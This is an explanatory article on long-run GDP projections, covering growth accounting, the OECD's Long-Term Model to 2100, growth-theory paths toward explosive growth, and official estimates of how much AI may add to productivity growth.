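# Long-run GDP forecasts and the possibility of growth far above trend

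## What do economists mean by trend growth and by growth far above it?

Long-run GDP projections are estimates of how much an economy will produce several decades from now. Finance ministries and international bodies use them to plan for pensions, public debt and climate change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes projections that run to 2100. In its baseline, growth in the world's potential output slows from about 2.9 percent a year today to about 1.3 percent in the second half of the century, according to Guillemette in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off*. Some economists and AI researchers argue that output could rise far above any such path if machines come to do most of the work that people do now. Growth theory can help judge that argument only once "trend" and "far above" are clearly defined.

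### Real GDP and potential output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The flour a baker buys to make bread is not counted separately, because its value is already included in the price of the bread. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates real GDP by valuing output at current prices and then removing price changes, mostly by dividing each component by a matching price index (BEA, *Glossary*, 2019). If the money value of output rises 5 percent in a year and prices rise 3 percent, real GDP has grown about 2 percent.

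The method used to add up output matters when one product improves very fast. BEA weights each year's changes in quantity using prices from two adjacent years, so a good that becomes abundant and cheap can lose weight in the total. If a product makes up 4 percent of spending and its output grows 50 percent in a year, it adds roughly 2 points to GDP growth. Once its price has fallen so far that it makes up only 1 percent of spending, the same 50 percent growth adds about half a point. A thousandfold increase in computation could therefore raise real GDP fairly modestly.

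GDP divided by population is GDP per person, the usual rough measure of living standards. Writers often don't say whether they mean growth in total GDP or in GDP per person, and the difference is large. Of the 2.9 percent above, only about 2 percentage points are growth per person.

Comparing countries, or adding them into a world total, also requires a common currency. Market exchange rates swing from month to month and don't account for differences in local prices, such as a haircut costing less in Delhi than in Zurich. Economists mostly use purchasing power parities (PPPs), which the OECD's *Purchasing power parities* defines as conversion rates that eliminate differences in price levels between countries. If a basket of goods costs 100 dollars in the United States and 2,000 rupees in India, the PPP is 20 rupees to the dollar, regardless of the market exchange rate. The OECD's long-run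 series is in dollars at constant prices and 2021 PPPs.

That series tracks potential output, which is what an economy can sustain with its workers, capital and technology in normal use. Actual GDP falls below potential in a recession, when factories stand idle, and rises above it for a time in a boom, when firms run extra shifts. Jahan and Mahmud write in *The Output Gap*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, that demand in a boom pushes up prices, and central banks may raise interest rates to cool the economy. So a boom cannot keep output far above trend for long. AI could keep it there only by raising potential output.

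Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it by splitting GDP into a trend and a cycle, either with a statistical filter or by removing cyclical swings from the inputs to production. Jahan and Mahmud note that the estimates are least certain for the most recent years, so the start of a real break in growth could look much like an ordinary boom.

In arguments about AI, "trend" is often used more loosely to mean the long-run average growth rate, carried forward. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that GDP per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900. Most claims about departures from trend start from roughly that figure.

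### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection is a path that follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, publishes projections. The journalists Lawder and Cowan reported that its 2026 figures assume the tax, spending and tariff policies of early December stay in place for a decade. CBO can make that assumption without expecting Congress to leave the tax code unchanged for that long.

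Scenarios are projections that an author compares to see how much an assumption matters. Guillemette describes four for the energy transition, which differ in how quickly the cost of cutting emissions falls and how steeply climate damage rises. For AI, the research organisation RAND compares a "Tool World" of narrow systems with an "Agent World" in which general intelligence may emerge, and warns that neither is a prediction.

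Official labels do not always follow this usage. The OECD's *Real GDP long-term forecast* is a series of trend GDP and baseline projections. Its short-run "projections" are closer to forecasts, since they are meant to show the most likely outcome. Lombardelli points out that events such as the pandemic therefore fall outside the central case, and errors jump when one occurs.

### Where output comes from

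Economists relate output to inputs through a production function. The most common one, and the one behind the OECD's estimates of potential output, is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of capital and labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. In competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020) put this share at about one third in developed countries in *Economic growth under transformative AI*.

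Suppose an economy has 27 machines and 8 workers, with A equal to 1 and a equal to one third. The cube root of 27 is 3, and 8 raised to the power of two thirds is 4, so output is 12. Workers earn 8 of that and the owners of machines earn 4. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 24. Doubling only the machines raises output to about 15, a gain of 26 percent, because the same eight workers must run twice as many. To reach 24 without hiring anyone, the economy would need 216 machines, eight times the original number. This is why Trammell and Korinek say that accumulating capital in such an economy can raise output without limit, but at a growth rate that falls towards zero. By contrast, a 10 percent rise in A lifts output to 13.2 with no extra machines or workers.

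The Cobb–Douglas function is a convenient but fairly strong assumption. It keeps the shares of income going to capital and labour constant, and it fixes how easily machines can replace people. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that capital and labour have been harder to substitute for each other than the function implies.

*The OECD potential output estimation methodology* also places its productivity term differently, using "labour efficiency", which in effect multiplies the number of workers. With a capital share of one third, labour efficiency has to grow 1.5 percent to raise output as much as 1 percent growth in TFP, so figures for the two are not interchangeable.

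### Splitting growth into its parts

For small changes the Cobb–Douglas function turns into a sum:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour but not A, so they use a method called growth accounting. They subtract the weighted growth of the inputs from the growth of output and call the remainder TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), reports that output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, which left 0.8 percent for TFP, after rounding. The weights implied by these numbers attribute about 1 percentage point of the year's output growth to capital and about 0.7 to labour.

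TFP still accounts for less than half of output growth over a longer period. In BLS's *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*, output in the same sector grew 2.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, and TFP grew 0.8 percent a year.

TFP is a remainder, so errors in measuring anything else end up in it, and revisions can be sizeable. The same table has TFP growing 1.3 percent in 2024, while BLS (2026) gives 1.5 percent. The split also does not identify what caused the growth. When a better technology leads firms to build more data centres, the data centres count as capital, even though firms would not have built them without the technology. In the Cobb–Douglas economy above, if people keep saving the same fraction of income, a 10 percent rise in A eventually raises output by about 15 percent, because they invest part of the extra income in machines.

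### What compounding does

The table gives the level of output, starting from 1, at five steady growth rates.

| Growth per year | Years to double | After 15 years | After 30 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 39 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 | about 1,270 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | about 2,600 | about 350 million |

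One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, observes that growth of 10 percent or more has occurred many times in economies that were catching up with richer ones. Those countries could adopt existing technology, an option that the leading economies do not have. Growth of 30 percent is hard to interpret as permanent, given the figures in the last column, so someone who predicts it is predicting a phase of some years, or perhaps a few decades.

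Compounding also widens the gap between the most likely outcome and the average one. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has a 95 percent chance of growing 2 percent a year for 30 years and a 5 percent chance of growing 10 percent a year. Its most likely final output is 1.8 times the starting level, but the average, weighted by probability, is 2.6 times. A projection of the most likely path would correctly give 1.8, about 30 percent below the average.

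### Four ways to depart from the trend

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) sort models by how AI changes the path of output. Four of their categories involve a rise. Each path below starts with an economy growing 2 percent a year. It helps to picture the paths on a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, where steady growth is a straight line.

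A level effect raises output to a higher path, after which growth returns to its old rate. If a new technology makes the economy 10 percent more productive over a decade and then adds no further gains, growth runs at about 3 percent during that decade and returns to 2 percent afterwards. Output stays 10 percent above the old path permanently. Level effects can be large. A one-off tenfold gain spread over 30 years, on top of 2 percent trend growth, would leave output at 18 times its starting level, slightly more than 30 years of 10 percent growth would.

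A growth effect makes the trend line steeper. If growth rises from 2 to 5 percent and stays there, output is 2.4 times the old path after 30 years and almost 9 times after 75, and the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Korinek cite the Industrial Revolution as a historical example, which took world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year.

The line can also keep bending upwards. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. If an economy grows 2 percent a year for 15 years, 4 percent for the next 15, and then 8, 16 and 32 percent for 15 years each, its output after 75 years is about 4,600 times its starting level. For the first 45 years, though, it is smaller than the economy that moved to steady 5 percent growth at the outset.

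Aghion and colleagues' "Type II" explosion is a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. It occurs when the growth rate rises fast enough with output. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2 percent and is proportional to output. Output first doubles in 25 years. Growth is then 4 percent, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, so output becomes infinite after 50 years. More generally, if the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power b, output becomes infinite after 1/(b × g) years for any b above zero, where g is the initial growth rate. With b at one half and the same 2 percent start, that takes 100 years.

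Output cannot become infinite, and Trammell and Korinek add that physics also rules out growth at a constant rate forever. They take seriously the possibility that an economy follows one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other constraint limits growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise treats a strict singularity as physically impossible but a strong acceleration as possible.

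Common definitions of "explosive growth" refer to speed, so the phrase alone does not tell readers which path an author has in mind. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses it for growth ten times faster than today's, and cites a similar threshold of 30 percent a year for gross world product. An economy could cross that threshold during a very large level effect and later fall back to 2 percent growth. Early data would not show which path an economy was on either. After 30 years, the accelerating economy described above has reached 2.4 times its starting output, and the one heading for a singularity has reached 2.5 times.

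"Far above trend" could mean any of these four things, and whether growth theory allows it depends on which one is meant. A level effect requires almost no special assumptions, since any production function will produce one if A rises enough. A permanently higher growth rate requires a source of growth that does not run down. Acceleration requires that source to strengthen as the economy advances, and a singularity requires the feedback to be strong enough for output to double infinitely many times in a finite period. A model can therefore allow a tenfold rise in output and still rule out growth that keeps accelerating.

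## How does the OECD project GDP to 2100?

The OECD updates its long-run projections every two or three years, most recently in September 2025. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) extended the horizon from 2060 to 2100 and the coverage from 49 countries to the whole world. The figures come from the Long-Term Model, which projects each country's workers, capital and productivity one year at a time. It covers 139 countries individually and another 55 in three regional groups. For the richest countries, most of the projected growth in output per worker comes from a single assumption, that technical progress is 1 percent a year.

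### The production function

The core of the model is a Cobb–Douglas function for potential output:

Y = K⁰·³³ × (E × N)⁰·⁶⁷

K is the capital stock, which has included housing since the 2025 update. N is trend employment, the number of people in work after removing the effects of the business cycle. E is trend labour efficiency, which multiplies the number of workers. The OECD uses the same labour share, 0.67, for every country.

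Each projection starts from an estimate of where the economy stands in 2026. For the countries in the OECD's regular Economic Outlook, that estimate builds on the procedure in *The OECD potential output estimation methodology*. For the rest, the OECD applies a simpler version to World Bank data. The OECD then projects K, N and E separately and puts them back into the formula.

Like TFP, labour efficiency is a remainder, which the OECD works out from the other three quantities. Rearranging the formula gives:

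Y/N = E × (K/Y)⁰·⁴⁹

The exponent 0.49 is 0.33 divided by 0.67. If a country produces 100,000 dollars per worker and has capital worth 3.4 years of output, its labour efficiency is 100,000 dollars divided by 3.4 to the power of 0.49. That power is about 1.8, so labour efficiency is about 55,000 dollars. The formula has no separate terms for schooling and management, so this figure includes their effects as well as those of technology in the ordinary sense.

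If capital grows in step with output, K/Y stays constant. In the rearranged formula, output per worker then grows at the same rate as labour efficiency, which is therefore the source of long-run growth.

### Labour efficiency

The OECD projects the growth of labour efficiency as a sum of five components:

growth of E = technical progress + convergence − climate damage − abatement costs + momentum

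The OECD assumes that technical progress is 1 percent a year in every country. This rate is an input to the model, so research, schooling and investment don't change it.

Convergence is the extra growth a country gets from adopting methods already in use elsewhere. The OECD takes the US level of labour efficiency as the frontier and measures each country's distance from it in logarithms, so a country at half the US level has a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. Guillemette writes that a country with average institutions closes about 1.3 percent of its remaining gap each year. For a country starting at half the US level, that gives 0.013 × 0.69, or about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth. Technical progress brings its total growth in labour efficiency to about 1.9 percent a year at first. As the gap shrinks, so does the extra growth, which falls to about 0.3 points after 75 years, when the country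 has reached 77 percent of the US level.

The paper gives the average speed of convergence as 1.3 percent in its description of the model but as 1 percent in a note under a later chart. With the lower figure, the extra growth starts at 0.7 points and the country reaches 72 percent of the US level after 75 years. The difference matters for a projection of one poor country but not at the frontier, where the convergence term is zero.

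Actual speeds depend on three indicators: the World Bank's measure of the rule of law, the KOF Swiss Economic Institute's index of economic globalisation, and a measure of macroeconomic stability based on the level and variability of inflation. The OECD used data on the 139 countries from 1996 to 2023 to estimate how much each indicator matters. The table applies some of the resulting speeds to a country that starts at half the US level, ignoring climate damage and momentum.

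| Share of gap closed per year | Where this speed applies | Extra growth at first | Share of US level after 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.5 points | 66% |
| 1.1% | Emerging G20 economies | 0.8 points | 74% |
| 1.3% | Country with average scores | 0.9 points | 77% |
| 2.0% | Advanced G20 economies | 1.4 points | 86% |
| 2.6% | Fastest country | 1.8 points | 91% |

In the OECD's projection, even the fastest country doesn't fully catch up by 2100. The OECD also keeps the three indicators at their starting values, so a country with weak courts in 2026 still has weak courts in 2100.

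*A revised approach to productivity convergence in long-term scenarios* (Guillemette and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the model, in which labour efficiency depended on more factors, including years of schooling, product market regulation, income inequality and accumulated research and development. The OECD dropped that approach in 2025, mainly because data on several of these factors do not exist for most of the 90 countries it was adding. The older equations had also done poorly at explaining why labour efficiency was growing faster in some countries than in others. The new version is easier to apply to the whole world, but it has no term for research, so it cannot be used, as the 2017 version could, to estimate what would happen if a country's stock of research grew faster.

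The climate term links temperature to productivity. In the baseline, the percentage of world GDP lost equals the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, so the loss is 4 percent at 2°C and 9 percent at 3°C. The model projects 2.5°C of warming in 2100, which implies a loss of about 6 percent on this curve. The model's total is higher, at nearly 9 percent, partly because the hot and poor countries that lose most come to produce a larger share of world output. About two thirds of the loss comes directly from lower labour efficiency, and the rest comes from the smaller capital stock that a smaller economy supports.

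These losses are level effects. Each additional bit of warming lowers output permanently, but growth slows only while temperatures are still rising. Higher output also increases energy use and emissions, and the resulting climate damage lowers productivity. This negative feedback is weak. Growth that keeps accelerating would need strong positive feedback, with higher output raising productivity, but technical progress in the Long-Term Model does not respond to output.

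Abatement costs are zero in the baseline, in which the world's energy mix keeps changing at its recent pace. They arise in the scenarios where countries stop using coal by 2050 and cut oil and gas to small shares of their energy supply. The OECD takes these costs from its more detailed economic model, ENV-Linkages, and assumes that they fall either slowly or quickly. If they fall slowly and climate damage is at its median, world output in 2100 is still below the baseline, but if they fall quickly and damage is high, the transition pays for itself by the mid-2040s.

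The last component, momentum, covers whatever the other four do not explain at the starting date. Suppose labour efficiency in the country at half the US level is growing 1.1 percent a year in 2026, although the model predicts 1.9 percent. The OECD records the difference of −0.8 points as momentum and lets it fade with a half-life of about six years, to −0.4 points in 2032 and −0.2 in 2038. The country's productivity growth therefore picks up during the projection even though nothing about the country has changed.

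Many OECD countries have negative momentum, which Guillemette connects with the productivity slowdown across advanced economies. A simple catch-up model can't fully explain that slowdown. Letting momentum fade assumes that the causes of the slowdown are "persistent, but not permanent". If they are permanent, the projections for these countries are too high.

Momentum also determines how a sudden improvement would affect the projection. If American labour efficiency were growing 2 percent a year at the starting date, roughly 1 point of that would count as momentum, which would halve every six years. By the end of the projection, efficiency growth would be back at 1 percent and output would be about 9 percent higher than otherwise. So even if a new technology had already doubled productivity growth at the frontier, the OECD's method would project a modest increase in the level of output, not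 lasting faster growth, unless someone also raised the assumed rate of technical progress.

### Workers and capital

Employment depends mostly on population. The OECD takes the size and age structure of the population aged 15 to 74 from the medium variant of the United Nations' 2024 population projections. It then estimates what fraction of each age and sex group will work.

The OECD projects employment by following generations through their lives. Cavalleri and Guillemette (2017) developed this method in *A revised approach to trend employment projections in long-term scenarios*, using past employment rates adjusted for the business cycle. Suppose 70 percent of women in their late thirties have jobs today, compared with 60 percent of women ten years older when they were that age. The method carries the younger group's higher rate forward, so it projects that employment among women in their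 late forties will rise over the next decade. It assumes that people who have not yet entered the labour market will behave like the most recent generation that has. The OECD also includes increases in the retirement age that governments have already passed into law.

These assumptions can matter a good deal for individual countries. Official Indian data show more women taking jobs in recent years, and the OECD projects that this trend will continue, adding 0.7 percentage points a year to India's growth in GDP per person up to 2050. In Korea, the falling share of working-age people subtracts as much as 0.7 points a year.

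N counts only people. If machines took over much of human work, they would appear in the model as capital or higher labour efficiency. They could not add to the workforce, which follows the United Nations figures.

For capital, the OECD assumes that every country moves gradually toward a stock worth 3.4 years of output, the historical average among advanced economies. Some countries have still not reached that level by 2100. A country that goes from 2.8 to 3.4 gets a one-time gain of about 10 percent in output per worker. In the first years, a country's current investment rate matters more than the target. A boom in data centres could therefore raise the capital stock for a while, but the model would later move it back toward 3.4 years of output.

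The target also implies how much an economy must invest. To keep capital at 3.4 times output, net investment (what is left after replacing worn-out machines and buildings) must equal 3.4 times the growth rate. Growth of 2.9 percent requires net investment of about 10 percent of GDP, and growth of 1.3 percent requires about 4 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require 102 percent of GDP, more than the economy produces. An economy growing that fast would need far more output from each unit of capital than advanced economies have achieved so far, so the 3.4 target, while reasonable for the growth rates the OECD projects, would have to change in any scenario with explosive growth.

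### The assumed rate of technical progress

Guillemette takes the 1 percent figure from the average growth of trend labour efficiency in the advanced G20 countries over roughly the last 30 years. These are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most have lower labour efficiency than the United States, so the average reflects both progress at the frontier and their success or failure in catching up.

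Before 2019, the OECD's projections assumed 1.5 percent. The OECD lowered the rate to 1 percent because productivity growth had slowed across the advanced economies. As evidence that the cut was large enough, Guillemette points out that the United States now has slightly positive momentum, meaning that its labour efficiency is growing a little faster than the model's other terms predict. The model therefore no longer overestimates efficiency growth at the frontier. This is a sensible check on whether 1 percent fits the recent past, but it can't show whether the rate will hold for another 75 years.

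In a country at the frontier with a constant ratio of capital to output and no climate damage, output per worker after 75 years is 2.1 times today's level if growth is 1 percent a year, and 3.1 times if it is 1.5 percent. Since the rate is common to all countries, the lower assumption reduces output in 2100 by about 31 percent everywhere, before any effect through emissions.

The uncertainty about climate damage is of similar size. In the OECD's high-damage variant, warming reduces world output in 2100 by 36 percent, compared with nearly 9 percent in the baseline. Both figures include losses that have already happened, but today's economy is the same in both cases, however much of its past losses are attributed to warming. Allowing for that, switching to the steeper damage curve lowers world output in 2100 by roughly a quarter. Guillemette presents six scenarios to show how much climate assumptions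 matter, and all six use technical progress of 1 percent. He names the rate of technical progress as a source of uncertainty, but the scenarios don't show how much the projections depend on it.

### The baseline to 2100

The OECD projects that growth in world potential output will fall from 2.9 percent a year today to 2.7 percent in the early 2030s, 2.1 percent in the early 2040s and about 1.3 percent late in the century.

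Most of the slowdown comes from demography. Growth in the working-age population currently adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth. That contribution shrinks steadily and turns negative in the early 2080s, which accounts for about three quarters of the total decline of 1.6 points. Much of the rest comes from emerging economies getting closer to the frontier, which leaves less room for catch-up growth. China alone adds about 0.9 points to world growth today but is projected to add nothing by the late 2050s.

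Growth in output per person slows less, from about 2 percent a year to 1.25 percent by 2050, and then stays roughly stable. Output per person keeps growing mainly because labour efficiency does, at a world average of 1.3 percent a year up to 2050. Technical progress adds 1 percentage point to that rate and convergence adds 0.6, while climate damage subtracts 0.1 and momentum subtracts 0.2.

If growth moves smoothly between the published rates, the world economy in 2100 would be a little over three times its present size, and output per person would be a little under three times today's. If growth instead stayed at 2.9 percent, the world economy would be about 8.5 times its present size. Output could therefore end up far above the OECD's path without growth accelerating, as long as growth didn't slow down.

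Output per person also converges slowly across countries in the baseline. In the median OECD country, it rises from 66 percent of the American level in 2025 to 73 percent in 2050 and 86 percent in 2100. Up to 2050, it grows 2.6 percent a year in emerging G20 economies, compared with 1.5 percent in the OECD area. India overtakes China as the largest economy in the mid-2060s. Sub-Saharan Africa's share of world output rises from 3 to 13 percent, but its living standards make little progress toward the American level.

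Beyond 2100, labour efficiency growth in every country would have to approach the assumed 1 percent, apart from the effects of climate damage and abatement. Every other source of labour efficiency growth in the model either closes a gap or fades away.

### What the OECD holds fixed

The baseline holds the following constant, or takes it from outside the model:

- Technical progress is 1 percent a year in every country.
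- Labour receives 67 percent of income, however much capital an economy accumulates.
- The United States defines the frontier, and no other country's progress moves it.
- The rule of law, openness and macroeconomic stability keep their starting values, so each country's speed of convergence stays the same.
- Capital moves toward 3.4 years of output.
- Population follows the medium United Nations projection, and neither income nor climate damage affects it.
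- New generations enter and leave employment at the same rates as the most recent ones.
- Government policy stays as it is, except for reforms already in law and a gradual budget adjustment from 2027 that stabilises public debt relative to GDP.
- The energy mix continues to change along the trends of the past two decades.

Guillemette writes that readers should treat the scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions. Some of the data end in 2022 or 2023, so the projections only partly reflect recent policy changes, including tariffs. Revisions to a country's projection often come from new data or methods rather than a changed view of its prospects. The climate estimates ignore possible tipping points, which could make damage worse, and adaptation, which could reduce it.

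The paper's *Annex A. Additional methodological information* adds that the scenarios are highly stylised and "subject to enormous uncertainty". It warns against reading the estimated links between policies and growth as purely causal, since richer countries also find it easier to build good institutions. It also notes that output per person leaves out many aspects of well-being.

According to the annex, readers should take the projections to assume that any influence on growth that the model lacks stays as it is today. This matters especially for a new technology such as AI, which none of the model's terms represents. The OECD estimates AI's effect separately. One study, *Miracle or Myth*, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The December 2026 Economic Outlook gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6 points for productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic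 growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

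## How much do official projections add for AI, and how is the figure reached?

Most official estimates of AI's effect centre on an extra 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year for about ten years. Many of these figures come from multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the savings AI brings there. Two well-known calculations using this formula differ by a factor of ten.

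### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs, and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then do the same bookkeeping as before and have resources worth 1 percent of GDP left over to produce other things, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. If several tasks get cheaper, the gains add up:

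TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving in that task)

When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms will also order more of it and move some bookkeepers to other jobs. Hulten showed that economists can ignore these adjustments if the saving is small and markets already put workers and machines to their best use. A worker then produces about as much value in one job as in another, so moving a few changes total output very little.

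The approximation gets worse as cost savings grow. If a task that makes up 20 percent of costs becomes half as expensive, the formula gives a gain of 10 percent. The true gain is 11 percent if people need the task in fixed proportion to everything else, and 15 percent if they can switch towards it as easily as a Cobb–Douglas function implies. The error hardly matters for an estimate of 1 percent, but it would matter a lot for a technology that transformed most of the economy.

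### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in 2024. He multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure. He needed the labour share because wages are only part of what a task costs. His inputs give:

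0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI therefore raises TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the formula and got 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's answer would have been if he had taken only that row's input from Aghion and Bunel.

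| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

The gap comes from more than one input. Changing the exposed share and the profitable share together raises Acemoglu's estimate to 4.3 percent, and then using the larger cost saving raises it to 6.4 percent.

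The two calculations differ by a factor of only 1.5 on the cost saving, the input that experiments can measure most directly. They differ by a factor of 6.5 on how much of the economy AI can reach and how much of that firms will find worth automating, two inputs that involve far more judgement.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the cost saving were each a quarter too low, the estimate would be 42 percent of the true value.

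### The OECD's adoption paths

Acemoglu asked which tasks firms could profitably automate. *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD's 2024 paper on the United States, uses a forecast of how widely firms will adopt AI within ten years. It also includes savings that pass from one industry to another. If AI makes legal work cheaper, both law firms and the carmakers that buy their services gain.

The paper's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of yearly TFP growth corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of growth in labour productivity, or output per unit of labour. The second range is higher because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. Dividing the TFP figures by a labour share of two thirds gives almost the same range.

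A year later, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) extended the estimates to the rest of the G7. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues explain in a policy brief where their paper's three main inputs come from.

The OECD team uses a gain of 30 percent on each task, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. Experiments have found gains of about 14 percent in customer service and up to 56 percent in coding. The team treats the gain as a saving of all inputs, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk. It therefore doesn't multiply the gain by the labour share, a choice that would have raised Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 to 1.24 percent.

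Exposure estimates come from ratings of individual tasks in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Raters judged whether AI could make each task significantly faster, either with 2023 language models alone or with extra software built on them. AI could speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, but only about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. Both ranges depend on whether the extra software is included.

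The OECD team counts a firm as an AI adopter only if it uses AI in core business functions, so occasionally drafting an email with a chatbot doesn't count. They project that adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. By 2034, the projected share of adopters is between 30 and about 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and between 15 and 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan.

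If AI raises productivity by 30 percent in half of an economy's tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points in ten years, total factor productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent, over the decade. That adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and about 0.9 points to labour productivity growth once firms have invested in more capital.

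The OECD team ran three scenarios:

| Adoption | Past technology it follows | AI capabilities | Extra labour productivity growth per year, across the G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 2023 language models | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 2023 models plus added software | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 2023 models plus added software | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

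The projections add 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and the United Kingdom, depending on the scenario, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Japan and Italy. Much of the difference comes from what these countries produce. The five industries most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the American economy but only about 15 percent of the economy in Japan, Italy and Germany.

These are large effects by recent standards. Labour productivity in the G7 grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). By the same post's calculation, 1.3 points would add about 416 billion dollars to American GDP in one year. But Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that information technology added a similar 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth during the boom of the mid-1990s. In the most optimistic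 OECD scenario, AI therefore adds about as much to annual productivity growth as information technology did then, but for longer.

The OECD's Economic Outlook of 4 December 2026 gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6 points. Xinhua reports that the range starts from current levels of adoption and depends on people using AI more widely and more intensively. Fewer than 10 percent of individuals use AI every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganised their business around it. The OECD presents AI as a possible source of growth beyond its current projections, so the range is better read as a possible addition to its forecasts than as part of them.

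The new range is also almost the same as the one from 2024, although AI systems improved a great deal in between. In this kind of calculation, better models add little to the estimate until firms use them for more of their work.

### What CBO and the Bank of Canada add

CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, projects potential output from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock and potential TFP in private business outside farming (CBO, 2025). It uses a Solow-type growth model, in which TFP growth is an assumption, so it can allow for AI by raising that assumption.

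In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) lists the wider adoption of generative AI among the reasons for faster productivity growth. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts AI's addition to that growth at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Quartz quotes the report behind the outlook as attributing the gain to "generative AI applications currently in production". CBO's figure therefore appears to describe the spread of existing products, with little or no allowance for better ones.

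An addition of 0.1 percentage points makes little difference to the outlook. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows potential GDP growth slowing from 2.1 percent a year through 2030 to 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036, even with AI's help. CBO also sees only about a two-thirds chance that actual growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, so growth in any single year is too uncertain to detect an effect of 0.1 points.

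In its January forecast, CBO (2026) says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but some forecasters would put the middle higher. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now include a bigger boost from AI, though he doubted anybody could know the right number. The Trump administration expects total growth of 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI.

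Economists at the Bank of Canada use Acemoglu's formula directly. *Assessing global potential output growth* (de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will add about 0.4 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over the next ten years, roughly six times Acemoglu's own figure.

The difference comes from the inputs. The Bank of Canada team bases its exposure figure on an International Monetary Fund study, counting all the tasks in which AI can replace workers and half of those in which it assists them. The team uses the midpoints of Aghion and Bunel's ranges for the share of tasks worth automating and the cost saving, and adjusts the labour share using Acemoglu's paper.

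For other regions they scale the American figure up or down, using outside rankings of how well each economy develops and adopts AI. The effect is largest in the United States, followed by China, other advanced economies and then emerging ones. The euro area gets 0.2 points, which matches what European Central Bank staff expect if adoption is slow. They expect 0.3 to 0.4 points if adoption is faster.

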